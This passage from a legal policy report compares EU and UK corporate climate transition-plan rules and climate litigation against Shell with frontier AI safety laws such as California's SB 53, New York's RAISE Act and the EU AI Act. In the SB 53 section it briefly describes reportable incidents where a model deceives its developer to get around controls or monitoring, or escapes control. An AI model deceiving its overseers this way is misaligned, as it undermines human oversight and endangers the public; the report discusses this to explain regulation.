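The Commission's proposal also cited high energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, rising trade tensions, and the different approach of other major jurisdictions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that pressure from the United States made the EU's competitiveness agenda worse. The final directive's recitals do not mention American pressure, and the drafts do not show how much it influenced the decision on climate plans.

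Andreas Rasche, a Copenhagen Business School professor who also signed the scholars' letter, told ClientEarth that the competitiveness arguments were exaggerated. ClientEarth notes that the Draghi report itself attributes Europe's weakness to causes such as energy prices, labour shortages and missing infrastructure. Business was also divided, and more than 200 companies and investors, including Allianz, H&M and Nestlé, urged the EU not to weaken its sustainability rules. Their appeal covered those rules in general, so not all of them necessarily wanted a duty to carry out climate plans.

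### The Ombudsman's finding

The European Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission had prepared its proposal. According to ClientEarth, the Ombudsman found maladministration on 25 November 2025, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, because the Commission had sidestepped the impact assessment and public consultation that its own rules required. ClientEarth adds that the Commission had mostly met industry lobbies behind closed doors, and that there is no proof it checked whether the proposal was consistent with the EU's climate goals.

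The finding undermines the claim that the duty was disproportionate, because judging proportionality means comparing a burden with a benefit, and the Commission would normally do that in an impact assessment. The finding applies less directly to the deletion, because the Commission had proposed only to replace "put into effect", and Parliament voted to remove the whole article.

The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law, which the Ombudsman cannot do. In February 2026 ClientEarth reported that campaign groups and businesses were exploring a challenge to the Omnibus directive, based on the missing assessment and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor at HEC Paris, warned that if the court struck it down, the 2024 version could come back into force. Varden would then need a climate plan after all.

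## Laws that only require plans to be disclosed

Under the EU's reporting directive, a large company that has a transition plan must still publish information about it. Such a disclosure rule relies on outsiders to pressure the company. Investors can compare its plan with those of its rivals and, if they dislike it, demand a higher return or vote against the directors. No authority decides whether the plan is good enough. A company that abandons its plan may have to report the change, but abandoning it does not break the rule.

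A weaker version, called "comply or explain", lets a company leave out the required information if it explains why. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which writes the rules for companies listed in London, has used this approach for climate reporting since 2021.

### The Transition Plan Taskforce framework

Investors can compare plans more easily if companies cover the same topics. In April 2022 the British Treasury set up the Transition Plan Taskforce to write a common template, according to the FCA's *Sustainability reporting requirements*. The taskforce's final framework, published in October 2023, has three principles and five elements. The elements are divided into 19 sub-elements, according to IAS Plus' *Transition plan Taskforce publishes its finalised Disclosure Framework and supporting guidance*. The table is based on a chart in the taskforce's *The TPT Disclosure Framework*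 and adds what Varden Steel might disclose.

| Principle | Element | Sub-elements | Varden's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Foundations | Strategic ambition; business model and value chain; key assumptions and external factors | Its aim to halve scope 1 emissions by 2035, and its reliance on clean power and scrap |
| Action | Implementation strategy | Business operations; products and services; policies and conditions; financial planning | The furnaces it will close and build, and the €2 billion cost |
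| Action | Engagement strategy | Engagement with the value chain; with industry; with government, communities and civil society | Its talks with scrap dealers, other steelmakers and energy officials |
| Accountability | Metrics and targets | Governance, engagement, business and operational metrics; financial metrics; greenhouse gas metrics; carbon credits | Its yearly emissions and how much of the €2 billion it has spent |
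| Accountability | Governance | Board oversight and reporting; management roles; culture; incentives and pay; skills and training | Who is responsible for the plan, and whether bonuses depend on it |

Article 22 did not require companies to state the assumptions behind their plans. Stated assumptions make excuses easier to check. If Varden says in 2027 that its plan depends on a new grid connection by 2032, and the furnaces then open late, an investor can find out whether the connection was late too.

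However, the framework covers only financially material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Transition plan requirements consultation* (2025) asked whether a British transition plan requirement should use this test or a broader one that also covers a company's impact on the outside world. The consultation does not discuss AI, but the narrower test would suit catastrophic AI risk badly, because most victims of an engineered pathogen would own no shares in the AI developer, and its shareholders could lose no more than they had invested.

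In June 2024 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, took over the taskforce's disclosure materials. The foundation's sustainability board had issued a climate reporting standard, IFRS S2, a year earlier. In June 2025 the foundation published guidance on how to describe a transition plan under that standard, based partly on the taskforce's work.

This gave the British framework an international audience but no legal force, because IFRS S2 does not require a company to have a plan. A company that has one must disclose information about it, including its key assumptions. With or without a plan, a company must also disclose its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, any climate targets, and its performance against them. An investor could therefore learn a good deal about Varden even if it had never written a plan.

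### British policy in 2025 and 2026

The British government had promised much more than disclosure. It pledged to make financial institutions and the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms listed in London, "develop and implement credible transition plans" aligned with the 1.5 °C goal. In June 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero asked for views on two ways to begin:

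- Under Option 1, a company that had published neither a plan nor plan-related information would have to explain why.
- Under Option 2, every company covered would have to develop a plan and disclose it, possibly in a separate document as well as in its annual report.

The department treated requirements to carry out the plan and align it with net zero by 2050 as possible additions. It acknowledged that neither option would expressly oblige a company to act on its plan, and asked whether the law should do so or whether investor pressure was enough. In its response, the IRSG, a finance industry body in the City of London, supported using the framework of the IFRS Foundation's sustainability board as the baseline for British requirements.

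If the government added a duty to implement plans, the duty would cover only the parts under the company's operational control. The department also wanted to avoid undue legal risk for companies that had made their best efforts. This approach is close to the obligation of means in Article 22.

The FCA has since adopted something close to Option 1 for listed companies. In January 2026 it said it would not be appropriate to require plans while the government was still considering whether to do so. It proposed instead that each company state in its annual report whether and where it had published a plan, or why it had not. Linklaters confirms that the final rules, published on 30 September, include this requirement. The rules apply to accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027, with the first reports due in 2028, according to the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026).

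The same rules cover climate information more broadly. The FCA had proposed making the British version of IFRS S2 compulsory for most listed companies, but it kept the "comply or explain" approach after companies raised concerns about cost and competitiveness (Seers, 2026, *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies*, Reuters).

The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) requires a company that leaves out climate disclosures to summarise what is missing, explain why, and describe any steps it is taking or planning to provide them. It drops the old requirement to give a timeframe for those disclosures. Varden could therefore say for years that it was working on its scope 3 figures without committing to a date.

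Even so, most large companies do disclose under comply or explain. Seers reports that an FCA review found 92% of FTSE 350 companies complied with the older climate framework in their 2025 annual reports. The FCA can also censure or fine companies that break its listing rules, and Linklaters points out that a company choosing to explain must still disclose its principal risks under a separate rule. The 92% figure is good evidence that companies will publish climate information under a fairly soft rule, but not that investors used the information or that any company changed its plans because of it.

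The government had still not imposed a plan duty by 5 November 2026, when BusinessGreen's *'Now is the time to deliver'* (2026) reported calls for the prime minister to honour the promise. A separate government review of the climate reporting rules in company law should finish by spring 2027. For now, listed companies must say whether they have a plan, but the government has only pledged to make large companies carry out theirs.

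### EU reporting rules and bank plans

The Omnibus directive also narrowed the EU's reporting directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Varden is well above both thresholds. Ceren Çalık, an Istanbul lawyer writing on Oxford University's law blog, says that companies must still explain how their business models are compatible with the 1.5 °C goal. JD Supra has a narrower reading, that the directive requires companies to disclose a plan only if they have one. Under that reading, Varden would not need to have a plan.

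Detailed standards set out what companies report under the directive. The 2023 version required a company without a transition plan to say whether and when it would adopt one. In December 2025, EFRAG, which drafts the standards for the European Commission, proposed a much shorter set that kept a disclosure on transition plans.

EU banks have a stricter duty under a different law, the capital requirements directive. As amended in 2024, it requires a bank's management to draw up plans, with measurable targets, for the financial risks the bank faces from environmental and social change. The bank's supervisor assesses these plans and can require stronger targets or actions. This is almost the reverse of the disclosure model, because the supervisor reviews the plan but the directive does not require the bank to publish the plan itself, so outside investors may never see it.

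The supervisor, however, judges a plan by whether it keeps the bank safe. Suppose a bank has lent Varden €500 million, and a rising carbon price could leave the steelmaker unable to repay. The bank could help finance electric furnaces, but it could also demand more collateral or decline to renew the loan. Any of these might satisfy the supervisor, though only the first would cut emissions. Bank plans therefore show that a regulator can review plans for adequacy when it already has expert staff and a clear idea of the harm it wants to prevent. They do not solve the problem of deciding how much one company should contribute to a global climate goal.

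Bank supervisors also need disclosures from other companies. According to Çalık, the European Central Bank warned that narrowing the two sustainability directives could deprive supervisors of information they use to monitor financial stability.

### Whether disclosure binds a company in practice

Çalık's *From Statute to Courtroom* argues that the duty to carry out climate plans survives in another form despite the deletion of Article 22. A company that publishes a plan commits itself in substance to a path for cutting emissions, and investors, lenders and increasingly courts will hold it to that path. On this view, the Omnibus directive moved the duty from the statute into disclosure rules and litigation, where its content is harder to predict.

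This is partly convincing, because a lender that has read Varden's plan can make the furnace order a condition of its loan, and the promise then binds Varden by contract. But much of the legal evidence Çalık cites concerns duties that do not depend on disclosure. A Dutch appeal court found that Shell has a general duty of care to reduce its emissions, and the International Court of Justice addressed the obligations of states.

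A Paris judgment of 23 October 2025 against the oil and gas group TotalEnergies does concern a company's public statements. Greenpeace and other campaign groups had sued under French consumer law over the company's environmental communications. Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most Of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) describes specifically what each side won. The firm represented TotalEnergies, which may explain why the title emphasizes the dismissed claims.

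The campaigners had challenged 44 communications, and the court found three misleading. It ordered a subsidiary that sells electricity and gas to remove from its commercial website one statement about the ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050. The court objected that the subsidiary should have given consumers a fuller explanation, but it did not hold that the information about TotalEnergies' climate scenario was misleading in itself.

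The court rejected the claims about the group's institutional communications, including its 2021 rebranding and its statements on the role of natural gas and biofuels. It held that the consumer code's rules on misleading commercial practices did not cover these communications. It also said that judging the credibility of the company's climate scenario was not its role.

This gives Çalık's argument only limited support. The judgment shows that a net-zero claim can have legal consequences when a company uses it to sell something. But a transition plan usually appears in an annual report or on a corporate website, which looks much more like the institutional material that the court left alone. The court also did not order TotalEnergies to change its business. If Varden advertised "carbon-neutral steel" on its sales pages, a similar ruling might make it delete or explain the phrase, but it could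 keep burning coal.

Other laws cover annual reports, but they mostly test whether a statement was honest when the company made it. In Britain, directors commit an offence if they approve a report that they know is misleading, or are reckless about whether it is. Suppose that in 2027 Varden's board publishes a plan to build electric furnaces, fully intending to carry it out, but drops it in 2030 when steel prices fall. The 2027 statement was true at the time. Varden would have to be candid about the change in its next report, but the law on misleading statements would not require it to build the furnaces.

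British law also limits directors' liability for disclosures under the new standards if they appear in the strategic report, a section of the annual report. According to BDO's *Sustainability reporting requirements and regulations for UK companies*, directors are then liable only to the company, and only for statements they knew to be wrong or made recklessly.

Comparing legal texts can show what a company must publish, who may challenge it, and what a court can order, but not how often investors act on what they read or whether disclosure reduces emissions. Measuring the effect on emissions requires data on companies' behaviour.

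### The incentive to publish less

A company can avoid lawsuits over its plan by not publishing one, but this saves money only if the expected cost of lawsuits exceeds the financial benefit of publishing. Suppose a detailed plan would persuade lenders to cut the interest rate on Varden's €2 billion loan by a quarter of a percentage point, saving it €5 million a year. If the plan also brings a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit costing €100 million, the expected cost is €2 million a year, and Varden gains by publishing. If the chance rises to 10%, the expected cost is €10 million a year, and Varden is better off not publishing. More litigation may therefore reduce the number of promises companies publish, even though it makes published promises more binding.

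Disclosing a plan can reduce a company's risk as well as add to it. In its January 2026 consultation, the FCA argued that a company lowers its risk of greenwashing, or making misleading environmental claims, when it uses a plan to explain how it will reach its targets. The Paris judgment fits this view, because the court objected to a lack of explanation. But a company gains more from such a plan if it has already announced a net-zero target than if it has announced nothing.

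Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company that doesn't disclose a plan has to give a reason, which makes not disclosing a little more awkward. The FCA said in guidance on the older British rules that reasons should be full, clear and meaningful. Varden could still write that it has no plan because the future price of clean electricity is too uncertain, and this reason might well be true.

Like companies under these climate rules, an AI developer could avoid disclosure by not having a plan if the law required it only to disclose any safety framework it had. The developers with the weakest precautions would have the most to gain from doing so. California's AI law removes that option for large developers by requiring them to write a framework.

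## AI laws that already require published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 was the state's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to propose a policy. SB 53 follows their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047.

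Legislators had also narrowed SB 53 to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The EU similarly dropped outside review of companies' climate plans. But California kept the duty to carry out plans, which the EU had first tried to remove from its own law.

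### Developers and harms covered by SB 53

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

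Only large developers must publish a safety framework. A start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money before it has much revenue is in the lower tier. It must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

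The single-incident condition also leaves a gap. If an unsupervised model stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies over a year, the damage would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were a thousand separate incidents.

### What a framework must describe

AGORA's copy of the law lists ten subjects. A large developer must describe how it approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its framework;
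2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached one;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
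7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the company so that staff actually follow these processes;
10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law sets no standard for any of these. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could write under the fifth item that it does not use third parties.

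The law sets a modest minimum by defining a framework as "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page of ten refusals would not meet it, because it would contain no protocols. Above that minimum, the company decides how much to promise.

### Following and changing the framework

The duty to comply is much firmer. For example, Halvard AI, a hypothetical developer with $10 billion of annual revenue, promises in its framework not to release any model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen until experts have spent 500 hours trying and failing to break the model's filters. If Halvard releases such a model after only 300 hours of testing, it has broken the law, even if the filters are excellent and nobody is hurt.

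SB 53 does not limit this duty to best efforts, so in the terms used for Article 22 it looks like an obligation of result, although Halvard set the result itself. The duty also applies where the law on misleading statements often would not. Varden Steel could honestly publish a plan in 2027 and drop it in 2030 without having misled anyone, but Halvard would breach SB 53 if it stopped following its framework without changing the document.

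A large developer can change its framework fairly easily. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no agency has to approve the justification.

Halvard might therefore cut its promise to 200 hours on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the change on 30 March. A court might not accept this, because the law requires Halvard to publish the framework it follows, and the old one would still be on its website. Halvard would also have to publish a transparency report by the day of release, summarising its risk assessments, their results, any outside evaluators' involvement and other steps taken under the framework. If Halvard published the weaker framework on 1 March, a court could no longer object that the one on its website was out of date.

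Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years.

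### Incidents, false statements and penalties

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
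- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied Halvard's weights and did nothing with them, the theft would not be a reportable incident.

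Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer that violates its own framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees who work on these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach, and a court can order temporary relief. Members of the public can report incidents, but the state does not have to review their reports. The due diligence directive, by contrast, required authorities to assess substantiated concerns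 from outsiders and give reasons for their decisions.

For a company of Halvard's size, $1 million is 0.01% of annual revenue. If skipping the last 200 hours of testing let Halvard beat a rival and earn an extra $50 million, one maximum penalty would take back 2% of the gain. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find several, and bad publicity could cost Halvard far more than the fine. But by the test that Coglianese and Lazer apply to shelved plans, the penalty alone is too small to deter a profitable breach.

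### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one very close to California's. It has the same ten subjects, thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but it differs in several ways:

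- Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.
- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a share of the cost of administering the law.
- Penalties rise to $3 million for a repeat violation.
- The act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

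New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, so the state could ask for better information without a new statute. The law does not expressly let the office set safety standards or reject a weak framework.

Illinois became the third state to legislate when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and structure closely follow those of the other two laws. The Illinois law has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's and, like California's, protects whistleblowers. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027, but the duty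 to write and follow a framework starts a year later.

In 2028, Illinois will begin to require a yearly independent audit, a requirement that California dropped. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to staff with technical expertise in frontier model safety and may read the unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

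The audit tests whether the developer kept its commitments, not whether those commitments were adequate. If Halvard promises 200 hours of testing and completes them, it should get a clean report, even if that is far too little testing. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois limits this conflict of interest by barring each from having a financial interest in the other and by forbidding payment that depends on the result, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer so that it will be hired again.

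### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU imposes a general duty to control risk, and publishing a framework is one way a company can show that it has met that duty. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Whatever its revenue, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The Act also covers a broader range of risks than California's law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

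The Code of Practice gives more detail on how to comply with the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, so providers can show compliance in other ways. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code on systemic risk, adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

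This gives outsiders a standard that SB 53 lacks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework to cover both the Code and SB 53, and interprets the EU commitment as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice. If Halvard's rivals all test their filters for 500 hours, Halvard would struggle to defend 50. But the standard depends on available technology and industry practice, and even the best available safeguards may be too weak for the danger.

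The Code also covers resources and management, which get little attention in the American laws. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must state in its framework who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks. It must then give those people suitable staff, money, information and computing power, with its management bodies overseeing the allocation. A signatory with a strict testing policy would not satisfy this commitment if its safety team lacked the computing power to run the tests.

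The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For Halvard, 3% is $300 million. The power to order mitigation matters at least as much, because it lets the regulator reject Halvard's safeguards as inadequate.

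So far the office has emphasised discussion. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred first tool. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

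### The draft Great American AI Act

Frontier AI laws now share a requirement to publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this requirement and points to further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A federal law could extend the requirement nationwide while suspending the state versions.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four colleagues. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page text as a discussion draft, meaning the sponsors were seeking comments and had not yet introduced it as a bill.

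A House draft bill would require large developers to write and implement plans for addressing risks before they release new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Developers would report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The center's standards would be voluntary.

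The draft goes further than any of the three states on outside review. Licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would examine whether companies follow their frameworks and whether their safeguards are adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, and an auditor would need some such standard to judge adequacy. Licensing would also give the government a way to exclude lenient auditors, which Illinois lacks.

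In return, the draft would freeze state laws on the development of AI models for three years, unless Congress extended the freeze. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the freeze would not affect laws of general applicability or rules on what happens after a model's release, but could override all three state frontier laws. If Congress passed the draft before 2028, the Illinois framework and audit duties could disappear before they applied, as Article 22 did.

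### Comparison with Article 22

The AI statutes do not mention climate plans, so the comparison in this table is an inference from the legal texts.

| | Article 22 (2024) | SB 53 | Main differences in other AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| External goal | 1.5 °C and EU climate neutrality by 2050 | None | EU Code expects the state of the art |
| Dated targets | 2030 and every fifth year to 2050 | None; the developer sets capability thresholds | New York and Illinois also set no dates |
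| Actions | Main ways of cutting emissions and key actions | Approach to safeguards, security and incidents | New York requires a detailed description |
| Funding | Explain and quantify it | Not mentioned | EU Code requires suitable staff, money and computing power |
| Board role | Describe it | Internal governance, with no mention of the board | EU Code requires oversight by management bodies |
| Updates | Every 12 months, with progress on targets | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify a material change | Same in New York and Illinois |
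| Duty to carry out | Yes, as an obligation of means | Yes, with no best-efforts limit | Illinois adds a yearly compliance audit |
| Adequacy review | Authority supervises the plan's design | None | EU AI Office can order mitigation; federal draft has auditors judge safeguards |

The main contrast is in the first row and the last two. Article 22 set the goal for companies, so Varden could not have chosen 3 °C instead, but it was much more lenient about missed targets. SB 53 lets Halvard choose its own goal and then requires it to do what it promised.

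The definition of catastrophic risk establishes which harms count, but it is not an external goal because it sets no acceptable probability for them. Suppose Halvard estimated a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that its models would contribute to a catastrophe, and its framework treated that as acceptable. If Halvard published and followed the framework, SB 53 would give the Attorney General no obvious ground for objecting to the number.

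This makes SB 53 easier to enforce than Article 22 would have been. The Attorney General can see that a developer promised 500 hours of testing and did 300 without knowing how many hours are enough. An authority challenging Varden's 30% target would first have had to work out the right target for an individual steelmaker.

But SB 53 also rewards vague wording. A rival that promised only "appropriate testing" and did 100 hours would probably have complied, while Halvard would be in breach after doing 300. Halvard's lawyers would have good reason to suggest the rival's wording next time. The law relies on customers, employees, journalists and competitors to press companies for specific commitments.

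## Court orders to cut emissions where no plan law applied

No plan law applied to the oil and gas company Shell in April 2019, when campaigners led by Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued to make the company cut its emissions. More than 17,000 individuals joined the suit. The claimants relied on tort law, the general law on harm that one party wrongfully causes another. According to a summary by Milieurecht, a Dutch environmental law site, they asked for a cut of 45% by 2030 compared with 2019 or, failing that, 35% or 25%.

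Two Dutch courts have since agreed that Shell must reduce its emissions, but they disagreed on whether a judge can say by how much.

### The 2021 order against Shell

Dutch law makes people liable for damage they cause by breaching an "unwritten standard of care", the care society expects even where no statute requires it. Judges developed this standard in cases about everyday dangers, such as a 1965 case about a delivery man who left a cellar hatch open in a café. Courts weigh how likely an accident is, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to prevent. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains that Milieudefensie combined such cases with the Paris Agreement, the science behind its targets, and the European Convention on Human Rights.

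The Hague District Court (2021) accepted the argument and ordered Shell to reduce the group's emissions across all three scopes by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell had to achieve this reduction in the group's own emissions. It only had to make its best efforts to reduce the emissions of customers who burn its fuel, which are a significant part of the total, according to Natural Justice (2022), a legal campaign group.

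The Dutch court set Shell's emissions target and left the company to work out a plan. California's SB 53 does almost the reverse, requiring a framework but letting the developer choose what to promise. According to JD Supra, the Dutch court attached no penalty payments to its order, so if Shell had missed the target, the claimants could only have sued again for damages.

### Why the appeal court rejected the 45%

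In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order against Shell but upheld the company's duty of care. The judges treated protection from dangerous climate change as a human right and held that Shell and similar companies must limit their emissions (New Law Journal, 2024).

Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff discuss the court's reasoning in *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The court held that a company's responsibility does not depend on what governments or competitors do. It also found that the EU had not meant its carbon market or its two sustainability directives to cover all of companies' obligations. Shell therefore could not defeat the claim just by showing that it obeyed those laws.

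But to get an order, the claimants had to show that Shell was obliged to cut its emissions by 45% specifically and was in danger of breaching that obligation, according to the law firm Stibbe's summary, *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*. There was no such danger for scopes 1 and 2, because Shell had already set itself a slightly higher target.

The scope 3 claim failed because the evidence did not point to a specific target for the company. The 45% figure is a global average, and the court saw no clear way to apply it to one company, because sectors and countries need to cut emissions at different speeds. It also found no consensus on a figure for the oil and gas sector, according to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024). The judges did think that a civil court could set a target from scientific evidence.

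They also doubted that an order would help the climate. Shell resells oil and gas that it buys from other producers. If it stopped reselling a cargo of diesel, its scope 3 emissions would fall, but another trader could sell the same cargo to the same drivers. This objection is strong against a target that Shell could meet by trading less, but weaker against a limit on new oil fields. Nobody can resell oil that is still in the ground, although other producers might pump more.

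### One company's share of a global cut

Better climate science might not supply the missing number. Suppose the steel sector consists of Varden Steel and one rival, each making five million tonnes of steel a year. Varden emits ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide from its coal-fired furnaces, and the rival emits two million from electric ones. Scientists agree that the sector must cut its emissions by 45%, from 12 million tonnes to 6.6 million.

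| Rule for dividing the cut | Varden | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage cut for each | 10 to 5.5 million tonnes (down 45%) | 2 to 1.1 million tonnes (down 45%) |
| Same emissions per tonne of steel | 10 to 3.3 million tonnes (down 67%) | 2 to 3.3 million tonnes (up 65%) |

Both rules produce the total the scientists asked for. The first treats the companies alike but penalises the rival for having invested early. The second rewards the rival, and Varden would object that it cannot replace its furnaces that quickly. A real court would have to choose between the rules on grounds of fairness and cost, and also decide how much of the global cut the steel sector should make.

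Article 22 contained no rule for this choice either, so an authority judging Varden's plan would have had the same difficulty as the Dutch judges.

### The hearing at the Dutch Supreme Court

Milieudefensie appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. The court considers no new facts. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it reviews whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately, so Milieudefensie has to show a legal error.

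Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal judges had changed their standard halfway through. He said they drew on a broad range of sources to find that Shell had a duty, but looked only for scientific consensus when deciding what the duty required. Cox called these questions "two sides of the same normative coin" (Milieudefensie, 2026).

Cox has a point, because judges in ordinary negligence cases do not wait for scientists to agree on how to guard a cellar hatch. A court could also decide that Shell's fair share is a cut of at least 25%, whatever the exact figure, and order that minimum. But a judge can inspect a hatch and see what would make it safe, whereas no fact about Varden's furnaces determines whether it must cut emissions by 45% or 67%. A court that chose a figure would be dividing a burden among companies, most of which were not parties to the case.

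Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell calls a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. Its chief executive, Wael Sawan, has said that a ruling would not reduce customers' demand for fuel. According to *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), by Shell's opponent Milieudefensie, the company also argued in its written submissions that only lawmakers can weigh all the interests involved and that a target could cause energy shortages.

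Milieudefensie replies that Shell creates demand as well as meeting it, and that Shell's arguments contradict each other. Shell says that an order would endanger energy supplies, but also that other companies would replace whatever Shell stopped selling. Those claims conflict, unless rivals would need years to catch up. Milieudefensie also sees a contradiction between Shell's complaints that an order would bind only Shell and that it would affect other companies. These complaints are easier to reconcile, since an order against Shell could serve as a precedent against the others.

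By early December 2026 the Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, had not published an opinion. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts the judgment for the second or third quarter of 2027.

### The German rulings on BMW and Mercedes-Benz

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2026), dismissed claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz on 23 March 2026. The claimants, three directors of the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, relied on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. It held that lawmakers may not use up so much of the country's remaining carbon budget early that they have to restrict people's freedom drastically later. The directors argued that the carmakers were also using up too much of the budget.

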